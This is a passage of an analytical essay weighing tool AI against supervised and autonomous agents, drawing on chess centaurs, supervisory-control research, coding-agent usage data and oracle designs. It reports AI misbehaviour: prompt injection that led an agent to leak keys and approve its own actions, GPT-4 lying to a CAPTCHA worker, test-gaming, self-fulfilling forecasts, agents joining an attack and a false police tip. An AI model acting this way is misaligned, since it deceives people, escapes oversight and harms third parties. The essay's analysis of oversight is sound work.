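A system's options also affect how other people treat it. A hospital might show its patient records to a program that cannot send anything out, but not to one that could and chooses not to. The tool would then have better data than the agent, and might give better answers. The proof leaves this out because it holds everything fixed except the system's own options.

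Whether an agent is the better purchase therefore depends on how reliably it recognises when it should hold back, and the proof assumes this reliability.

### A tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on competition. Suppose people ask a tool how best to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be faster and more capable than any of their staff. A good plan makes full use of the best resources. So for almost any goal, Armstrong argues, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

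For example, a company might ask for the cheapest way to keep its customer records accurate over the next year. A plan to have the AI correct the records directly would probably score higher than one to have it write a report every morning for somebody to act on. The plan need not mention agents. Armstrong suggests that it might copy the tool's software into another system, or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

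In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that a tool is passive because it does what somebody asks and then stops. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan may be for people to turn it into an agent. This is right, but people can refuse the suggestion. Programmers could also make the scoring rule penalise the loss of human control, though it would be hard to recognise every plan that leads to it indirectly.

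The argument is strongest in an artificial case where the tool can consider every plan, including changes to itself. The discussion doesn't settle how far the argument applies to real systems. Its practical lesson is that a tool built to give honest advice won't necessarily remain only an adviser, because if agents really are cheaper, a good tool will report that. Another reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change may be the more realistic danger, since it requires no clever plan.

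### Advanced chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that later surpassed them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which a player may consult a chess program during the game. The program would calculate tactics while the human supplied strategy.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes between a human-engine team that plays better than the person would alone and one that plays better than either partner would alone. Once the engine is stronger than the person, only the second result is a reason to keep the person.

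Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments let players use whatever engines and helpers they liked. Shoresh (2024) reports in *Modeling the Centaur* that the human-machine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines at the time.

The computer chess expert Kenneth Regan found a less clear advantage in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances from these tournaments and a similar number by computers playing alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

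Gwern writes that the balance shifted around 2007, when victories increasingly came from human mistakes, even slips of the mouse. Later evidence suggests this date is too early for slow games. In 2013, *What are humans still good for?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarised a debate among computer chess players. Some thought people no longer added anything at ninety minutes per game, but still did when they had a day for each move. In games of a minute or less, the human had added nothing for some time.

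A 2014 tournament tested the ninety-minute case. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), written by the tournament's director, reports that after 18 of 29 rounds centaurs had played 96 games against engines running alone. They had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5. Twenty of the 24 wins came with the white pieces, which the centaurs had slightly more often, but they still scored about 54% if we weight the two colours equally. So people were adding something, mostly by preparing openings that gave White an early advantage. But one privately developed engine, running on powerful hardware, had an even score against the centaurs.

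The centaurs also made human mistakes. Nickel describes a player who missed a winning attack because he was too quick to trust several engines that scored it as a draw. Stockfish found the win when somebody later gave it three minutes on the position.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, gave people the best chance to keep contributing. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he could win by researching openings more deeply than his opponents before neural-network engines became widely available. In the championship he won two games, one because of an opponent's clerical error. A commenter in *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, an online discussion, adds that the other opponent had withdrawn. In his hardest game, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring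 to make his opponent advance one pawn, a plan he thought was longer than the engines could calculate, but the game still ended in a draw.

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that by late 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments were draws. This suggests that people rarely improve on the engine's moves enough to win. It does not show that they make the play worse, because a player who only copied the engine's moves would also draw nearly every game.

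Ciancarini and Pareschi cite research on tournaments in which ordinary chess ability mattered less once strong engines were involved, and skill at choosing and configuring the engines mattered more. But machines can take over that work too. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), from the same economics blog, describes a program that switches between as many as ten chess systems and played better than AlphaZero, one of the strongest engines, did alone.

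Ciancarini and Pareschi write that when the machine is far better at a decision, the person has fewer and fewer chances to improve the machine's choice but can still spoil it. Gwern's account of chess is therefore right about the direction of the change, though he dated it at least seven years too early for slow games.

Chess is unusually favourable to machines because it has fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner, so it can't settle what will happen in medicine or management. But a broader review offers similar evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combinations did better in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. If that pattern holds,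 the benefit of a human partner should shrink as AI improves.

### When quality matters more than speed

Drexler accepts much of the intelligence argument but concludes that developers can use reinforcement learning to improve services like his translator without giving them goals beyond the current job. He expected such specialised systems to outcompete agents economically, even though agency has advantages.

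In a passage from his book *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had objected that an economy has too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before the work was finished. Drexler's service for developing new services would meet this objection without a general agent, but customers may still find a general agent more convenient because they can give it a new task immediately.

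A different reply is that speed matters very little for many decisions. In the discussion of correspondence chess, one commenter gives the examples of hiring somebody, designing a mass-produced item, and choosing a spouse. Making these choices a hundred times faster has little value, because it takes months or years to find out whether they were good. Another commenter answers that only a few people in a large company make such decisions. That is true, but those few decisions may matter more than all the others.

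A simple calculation shows when an owner should pay for approval. Suppose the machine makes a serious mistake with probability p, the approver catches a fraction q of these mistakes, and each mistake she misses costs L. Suppose also that she spoils a good proposal with probability r, at a cost of M. If c is the cost of her time, approval is worth paying for when

pqL − rM > c

Suppose the reviewer spends 6 minutes on each task, which costs $6. The machine makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, at $20,000 each, and she catches half of them, so her checks save an average of $10 per task. If she also spoils one good proposal in 500, at $1,000 each, she loses $2 per task. The owner should keep her, because the remaining $8 is more than the $6 her time costs.

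Now suppose the machine improves to one serious mistake in 10,000 tasks. Her checks save only $1, while her own errors still cost $2. The owner would do better without her even if she worked for free, which is roughly what Gwern thinks happened in chess.

But if each mistake cost $20 million, her checks would still save $1,000 per task, far more than the $6 they cost. This helps explain why surgeons still direct their robots although many software companies let agents run. The calculation depends on whether approvers catch mistakes, and it can mislead when somebody other than the owner bears the loss, because a company that pays little for the harm it causes will remove the person too early. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, or even stop it in some places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

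### The 2012 prediction

In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky wrote that a tool version of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was possible and "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Eleven years later, readers of an online forum tried to judge this prediction in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* One reader credited Karnofsky with anticipating generative AI, which produces text or images on request, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

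*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, lists companies' 2025 announcements about agents. In January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the age of AI agents, and Google presented agents that could learn a task from one demonstration. The 2026 incidents that Bengio discusses involved agents of this kind. By late 2026, the leading companies were building agents on purpose, so Karnofsky's prediction had failed as a forecast of what companies would build by default.

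He was right about some of the engineering. Chatbots first reached the public mainly as systems that answered questions, and calculation and action have remained separate steps. But this also made it easy to turn these systems into agents, as Tallinn had warned, because developers did not have to invent a new kind of AI.

Gwern's forecast was better, though the evidence supports his economic argument more clearly than his argument about intelligence. Companies said they were building agents because agents would be useful at work. But language models acquired much of their ability just by predicting text, before anyone let them act. Gwern later added a note to his essay about how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after this training.

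Tools have not disappeared. A company can still choose one if it is willing to pay for the human minutes.

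## The case for supervised autonomy

Supporters of supervised autonomy would spend those human minutes on setting goals, reviewing plans, and interrupting when the work goes wrong, mainly because attention is scarce. An engineer who has to judge forty commands in an afternoon will have little attention left for what the commands are supposed to achieve.

### The supervisor's cycle

Engineers worked out this division of labour long before coding agents existed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, divide the supervisor's job into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, calls the instructing step "teaching" and adds that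 the supervisor must discover when the machine fails or completes its task.

With the customer records, the engineer would first decide that a blank answer about advertising counts as a no and write that into her instructions. While the AI worked, she would watch a running count of the yeses and stop the run if the count jumped. Afterwards, she would add a check for blanks to the instructions she keeps for the next transfer.

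The parts of the cycle repeat at different speeds. Small corrections during monitoring take moments, while a lesson may not affect the work until the next job. An operator who approves each command spends nearly all her time on quick corrections. Supervised autonomy is meant to free her for planning and learning, which are slower.

Sheridan and Hennessy saw trust as a particular difficulty in supervising machines, because an operator acts on how reliable she believes the machine to be, whatever its real reliability. If she trusts it too little, she wastes time checking its lower-level functions, and if she trusts it too much, she hands over work she does better herself. They cite research in which novices sometimes chose the computer even though available evidence showed that they themselves were better and faster at the task. Layers of automation also hide what happens beneath them, which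 is efficient in normal operation but makes the state of the system hard to work out in an emergency, when the supervisor is most needed.

The case for supervised autonomy has to rest on particular ways of dividing the work between people and machines, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Sheridan wrote in a retrospective published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society that some combination of people and automatic machines works better than either alone, but this is too optimistic as a general rule.

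### Mindell's history of working machines

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT who spent years building undersea robots, argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that working systems end up with a changing mix of human and machine control. He says engineers often begin by imagining full autonomy, then add human controls as the machine moves from the laboratory to the field.

His favourite example is the Apollo 11 landing. Neil Armstrong switched the computer to a less automated mode, in which he controlled the craft's attitude with one hand and its rate of descent with the other, and the computer carried out his commands. He did not switch it off at the last minute and land by hand, as legend has it. The engineers had first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. Soviet spacecraft of the time had simpler analogue computers, yet they were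 more automated and gave their crews less to do and less control.

Mindell found something similar in deep-ocean exploration. The engineer James Kinsey wanted to build vehicles that could follow faint traces in the water to hot vents on the seafloor without human help, but he came to think this was the wrong aim. Exploration tasks are poorly defined, so his programs relied on assumptions that might not hold where the vehicle was going. And when a vehicle suddenly headed southwest, the people on the ship could not tell whether it had malfunctioned or was following its programming. According to MIT News' *Robots and us*, better communications made fully automated submersibles less useful, because even a little contact with people made the vehicles more effective.

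Mindell calls his ideal the "perfect five", after the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale. He means a system that people can move up and down the scale as the situation changes. This is looser than the literal level 5, which describes a machine that acts only with approval and would therefore be a directed tool. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, he said that his book contains 30 to 40 examples, and that human judgement tempered the autonomy in every one.

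That is a good record, but part of it comes from how Mindell defines autonomy. He says that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" that makes it useful. An agent told only to get the records into the new database by Monday has such a wrapper too, since somebody chose the goal and will look at the result. If that counts as human control, hardly any system could be a counterexample to his claim.

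His cases also had plenty of staff. When he worked on Jason, a remotely operated undersea robot, the control room held a pilot, an engineer, a navigator and a chief scientist, and had room for another ten or twenty people. An employer who wants one person to run a dozen agents is planning for far fewer people per system.

His forecasts have been less accurate than his history. He expected fully driverless cars to stay in niches such as campuses and military bases, but driverless taxis now work on ordinary streets in several cities. In a later Robohub interview, *On the future of human centered robotics*, he says that the strongest chess players are often combinations of human and machine, which is no longer true. His examples show that a more capable machine can leave people with more control, but whether it does depends on what the owner wants.

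### Sharing the plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system with supervised autonomy built in. Suppose an employee asks it to book a shuttle to work. It proposes a plan in ordinary sentences, and she can rewrite any step. Nothing starts until she accepts the plan. A lead program then assigns each step to a more specialised program, which might browse the web, write code or handle files. She can pause the work, take over the browser to choose a different seat, and hand it back. If the plan has to change, she must approve the new one.

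The system interrupts her for individual actions only when they might be hard to undo. Its developers classified each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling down a page never is, so it goes ahead without her approval, while uploading a file always is and requires it. Clicking a button might be, so a language model determines whether to request approval. This avoids many requests, but it leaves the model to select which of the doubtful cases she sees.

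To estimate the value of human help, the researchers replaced the person with a second language model and gave the system 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant skills.

| Simulated helper | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the system asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A more capable model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| An equally capable model with notes on each task | 51.9% | 10% |

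The large gain in the last row took more help than it appears to. The helper answered requests, commented on the plans, and supplied the final answer itself in the 18% of tasks where the system produced none. Its notes contained a human-written plan for solving the task, often with the answer in it, so the helper's own answers could account for most of the improvement of 21.6 percentage points. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in whenever they like, but real users also rarely have the solution in their notes.

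Twelve people then tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices at an aquarium. They liked editing the plans, mostly to add preferences the system could not have guessed. They wanted it to ask before paying, though several saw no need for it to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. One said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

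The same people were less careful about checking the results. One noticed that the system was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. The stakes were low, so this may have been a sensible use of their time. But later work suggests better displays may not solve the problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a 2026 paper on agents' accounts of their own work, cites three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who found that an interface designed to help people find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. The paper also cites interviews with seventeen developers, who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

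Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the system, including prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in a web page or other material it reads. No attack worked with the normal protections on. When the researchers disabled them, hidden instructions got the agent to give away private keys, and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. Human approval is therefore a safeguard only if the agent can't grant it to itself. The good result was partly due to the isolated environment in which the system ran, which would have contained some of the damage even if a user had approved a bad action.

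### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers have the most experience of supervising AI agents, and the largest records of what they do come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

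Many users did change them. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

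Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. This interpretation fits Sheridan's cycle well, but it is generous, since experienced users still interrupted only 9% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported the same figures under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

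Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. In about a third of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is what a supervisor should do. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. Selection is also a problem, because anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was unusually keen and may have been more willing than most to trust the agent from the start.

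The longest turns also grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so most people were still checking in far more often than the small group who let the agent run for long periods.

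The agent does some of the supervising itself by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. But this only helps when the agent recognizes that it is uncertain. It will not ask about a blank answer on advertising if it assumes that blank means yes.

### Who decides what

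Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. The agent made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

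This is close to the arrangement that supporters of supervised autonomy recommend, and people adopted it without being required to. But dividing planning from execution can leave the agent with an important choice that a person should make. What to do with the blanks looks like a detail of the code, so people would probably leave it to the agent, though it determines who receives advertising without having agreed to it.

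Users who knew the subject did better. A novice's prompt led to about five agent actions on average, and an expert's to about twelve. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, but it used a model to rate both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user who sounded competent may have scored better on both. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that supervision requires people who understand the work.

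This evidence all comes from one vendor's records of people who chose its product. Most of it concerns software, where a supervisor can test whether the result works. In law or medicine, checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it. The records also don't show what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone used the code or found a serious fault in it. The study of decisions excluded sessions that ran without a person present, which are a substantial share of use and where supervision is most in doubt.

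Surveys from outside Anthropic found similar preferences among developers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers reported watching the agent's output and intervening when needed, most often because it had misunderstood the task, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work, using ad hoc practices that keep changing.

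### Automatic approval becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several individual and team plans would by default no longer ask for approval of each action. In October the company said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps on similar plans.

In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier stopped the agent from shutting down processes across about two thousand computing units, which would have destroyed ongoing training runs.

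Anthropic's case for the change starts with how people used the old system. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. This is the best evidence so far that people exercise more judgement over plans than over single commands, though a rejected plan may reflect a change of mind as easily as a caught mistake. Anthropic also compared the classifier with paid reviewers, and the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands.

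The company reports that among its team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for inclusion in a program. Auto mode may have caused less than the full 25%, because people chose whether to use it and the more productive developers may have chosen it first. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the extra code.

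The evidence on harm has similar limits. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

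### Too much autonomy, or too little

Advocates of directed tools can object that supervised autonomy already gives the agent too much control. By default, the agent now keeps working if the user walks off, whereas before nothing happened. That moves it from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale to about level 7. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click OK every few steps will not make them safe, but he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker is looking for commands the classifier will miss.

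Supervision may also weaken the skill it requires. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review. An engineer who has not written a conversion for a year may still be able to stop one, but she will be slower to recognize a reason to stop it.

People who expect autonomous agents to win can argue that supervised autonomy is only a temporary stage. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM and found that they mostly controlled risks by making the agents less autonomous or giving them simpler goals. These limits also made the products less useful, and the developers hesitated to add safeguards that reduced a product's value. If every limit makes a product less useful, competition will put pressure on all of them. At Anthropic,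 the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Mindell would answer that people choose where to stop automating, and his submersibles show that they sometimes return to less autonomy. But Anthropic dropped requests to approve commands in auto mode partly because people approved nearly all of them. People do not yet approve nearly all plans, but the same argument will apply if planning improves until they reject only 3% of plans too.

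## Is an AI that only answers safer?

Unlike a supervised agent, which keeps working until somebody stops it, tool AI affects the world only when somebody acts on its answer. This prevents some kinds of harm, but people ask for answers in order to act on them, and a person who follows a bad answer can do damage. Much of the writing on this problem concerns oracles, which are AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions.

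### What the summary leaves out

Karnofsky's tool would show the user a summary of each plan. Armstrong pointed out that an effective plan for a large goal might consist of many small steps, such as sending emails and typing commands, so the user would have to judge it by the summary. Somebody therefore has to tell the program what counts as a good summary. *Tools versus agents* considers the rule that people in the future should agree the summary was good, but a plan that ended by altering people's minds would satisfy it. People can't correct the rule by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the plans behind them would do. They can practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considers a weak safeguard but better than nothing.

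A summary can also leave out the worst effect by accident. *Superintelligence 15*, from Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to a book by Nick Bostrom, points out that a short preview must omit nearly everything about the future. An AI that has misunderstood what the user values can't tell which details she would object to. In the customer-records example, a tool that treats a blank as a yes could honestly report that every record had arrived complete.

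In *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, Grace answers the worry about deliberate deception. Suppose the goal is to make paperclips. A program could search for the words that would lead to the most paperclips once the user had read them, which would favour persuasive words over true ones. Or it could search for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if somebody carried it out. A plan would then keep its high score even if nobody would accept it, so disguising it wouldn't raise its score. The user may still overlook a bad effect, but the program won't have chosen the plan because it hides one.

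This is a good reply for a program whose search procedure was written by a person. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* made the related objection that Armstrong assumed nobody could inspect the tool's reasoning, although many systems at the time stored their knowledge in readable form. The most capable systems now are neural networks, whose reasoning is hard to inspect, so Armstrong's assumption fits them better than the objection does.

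### People as the system's hands

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern calls drivers who follow a map program its "appendages". Following its directions can cause harm even when the program gives no driver false information.

In an example of Braess's paradox, 4,000 drivers have two routes into town. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, everyone arrives in 65 minutes. Then a map program shows them a very short lane that joins the two narrow roads. Any single driver saves time by using it, so all 4,000 do, and the journey now takes 80 minutes. Nobody can do better alone, because switching back to a wide road would take 85. Each driver approved her own route, but none was in a position to see that their combined choices would slow everyone down. Gwern notes that people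 regularly accuse navigation apps of causing this paradox, especially in Los Angeles.

A system can also recruit people more directly. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, and got a human worker to solve it by claiming to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 was acting as an agent in this test, since it could message strangers. A tool that replies only to its user has fewer people to recruit, and the user knows she is talking to a machine.

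Relying on people to carry out plans provides some protection. Armstrong gives the example of a plan to kill a list of people one by one. An agent could carry it out, but people following it would stop after the first few deaths, so a tool that took this into account would give the plan a low score. But he concludes from the same reasoning that the highest-scoring plans would be ones that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late, and that many would bring people back to the tool for further advice. This follows only if the tool predicts how people will react to its plans. Grace's version scores plans as if people will carry out whatever it proposes, so it doesn't favor plans that people won't want to stop, though some of its plans will be useless because nobody would finish them.

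### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The problems that Gwern takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) include two ways an oracle could make its own work easier. Its answers might lead users to ask simpler questions or to make the world simpler. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this would be a concern if the AI were maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions. For example, a program that forecasts how many beds a hospital will need would be right more often if the hospital stopped accepting emergencies.

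A forecast can also affect its own outcome without any such long-term aim. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) calls a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the prediction is public. An experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, shows how far a fixed point can be from what would have happened otherwise. They simulated 26 companies whose investors and customers reacted to an oracle's profit forecasts. If a company would have earned b without a forecast, then after a forecast of o it earned

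0.7b + 0.6o

A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6. A forecast comes exactly true when o = 0.7b + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75b, or 10.5 for this company. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would do best to forecast 10.5, which would raise the company's profit by 75%.

Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if it were made. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run, while a forecast that it is sound can prevent one. Bengio and colleagues note that even a purely predictive AI could then effectively choose which forecast comes true.

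Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone and scores it automatically once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer. In the simulation, the oracle learned to do this almost perfectly. Its public forecasts stayed inaccurate because it kept forecasting 6 for a company that would earn 7.8 as a result of that forecast.

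So this remedy makes the oracle less useful wherever people respond to what it says. The remedy also requires outcomes that a machine can measure. An oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests it when the oracle's answer is hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that people already consider safe. Combining answers can undo this protection. Suppose people trust all 32 possible five-bit answers. If two oracles each supply half of a ten-bit answer, there are 1,024 possible results, and one made of two safe halves may be dangerous.

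*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests making predictors compete. If each earns its score by beating a rival, neither gains from making the world easier for both to predict. The paper also warns that forecasts that influence their own outcomes could arise without anyone rewarding them directly. A model might search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or companies whose models made such predictions might outcompete the others.

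All these proposals change how people train or score the system. Removing its ability to act does not stop a forecast from affecting events by influencing what its readers do.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. He argued that building a safe tool would involve most of the same problems as building a safe agent, and would require the same skills.

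Karnofsky described a tool that goes through every possible action and predicts the result. Yudkowsky objected that no program can do this for a hard problem. A computer can calculate the effect of any move on a Rubik's Cube exactly, yet researchers needed about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are always enough to solve it. A planner that improved on human plans in science or strategy would have to choose which possibilities to consider, and might have to do original research and write new programs. People often couldn't check its conclusions. For example, even an expert could not tell by reading a DNA sequence it proposed whether the resulting protein would cure cancer.

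The obvious remedy, rewarding the tool for explaining itself, requires somebody to define a good explanation. If the score depends on how accurately the user foresees the result, the tool could tell a patient that nothing will help him, leading him to give up treatment and make the forecast come true. If the score depends on how well the patient does, the tool could lie about a treatment's risks to get him to accept it. The programmer has to find a formula that prevents both outcomes, which is close to the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid by building a tool.

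Yudkowsky went further in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, arguing that an answering machine needs a goal of answering questions, and that this goal produces others, such as gathering information and improving its own code. He wrote that "powerful optimization pressures are scary things to be around." According to *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, Bostrom also seemed to treat a strong enough search as more or less a goal.

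Grace doubts that search alone is enough to make a system dangerous. A program that describes the consequences of a user's plan searches countless possible descriptions for an apt one, but it selects for accuracy, not for an effect on the world. Another participant in the discussion added that he could pause an ordinary problem-solving program halfway and predict exactly what it would do next. He expected dangerous agents to arise only inside less transparent searches, such as those that use neural networks.

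Yudkowsky was right that "it only makes suggestions" does not specify a safe program. He argued less convincingly that every capable program must contain a dangerous goal, because a program can search for accurate descriptions without searching for influence. With neural networks, nobody can yet confirm which kind of search training has produced.

### One network in two uses

The same trained language model can be a tool or an agent, depending on the software around it. An agent's software runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the conversation and prompts the model again. It can repeat this for hours. Karnofsky's separation of calculation from action therefore still exists in the software.

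When developers train a model on long tasks, they let it attempt many and reward the attempts that succeed. Suppose that 1% of steps present an obstacle, such as a missing permission, and that a cautious model stops and reports each one. It will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a 200-step task only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Stopping therefore loses it little reward on short tasks but most of the reward on long ones. Unless developers also reward stopping or penalise bad workarounds, training on long tasks will teach the model to keep going past obstacles.

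*If Anyone Builds It* claims more generally that AIs become more "driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the answers the tests expected instead of solving the problem. A model with no power to act could cause the same trouble by writing that code in a chat window, where the user could copy it into her program. Taking away an agent's ability to act therefore doesn't undo the effects of its training.

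Scientist AI is an attempt to restore the separation in training, by never rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues don't even allow developers to choose between two versions of the predictor by checking which one's forecasts came true in use. Developers may record what happened, but only as data for training a later version. If each of several possible forecasts would come true because it was made, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can audit.

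They illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where forecasting an upward move makes that move more likely. A predictor that favours no outcome must treat the two directions as mirror images. It therefore can't push the number towards 10 from both above and below, because it would also have to push it towards −10. But it could keep returning the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. This matters because an oracle that made the world easier to predict would probably do so by making it more stable. Preventing this must rely on the rule that nothing in training rewards the predictor for such stability.

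Even then, the risk depends largely on what people ask. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that asking for an action plan could bring back some of the danger, because choosing highly probable plans might resemble maximising a reward. Using the predictor as a guardrail avoids such requests, because an agent makes the plans. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent checks and operational controls across the rest of the system.

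### With and without the power to act

Two incidents from July 2026 show what an AI can do with direct access to other people's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

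Requiring a person's approval would almost certainly have stopped the false tip. The tip was a single message in plain English to an obvious recipient, and anyone who read it would have had reason to reject it. The police also complained that the incident took two months to detect and report, whereas an approver would have known about the message before it was sent.

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case. Reviewers would have stopped it if they had noticed that the target belonged to another company, but in a cybersecurity evaluation they would have expected many commands to look like attacks. METR counted about 1,200 agents communicating with one another. At three agents per reviewer, as in the earlier example with a request every 30 seconds, the evaluation would have needed about 400 reviewers. Nobody would have run it that way, so a strict approval rule would probably have prevented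 the attack by making the evaluation much smaller.

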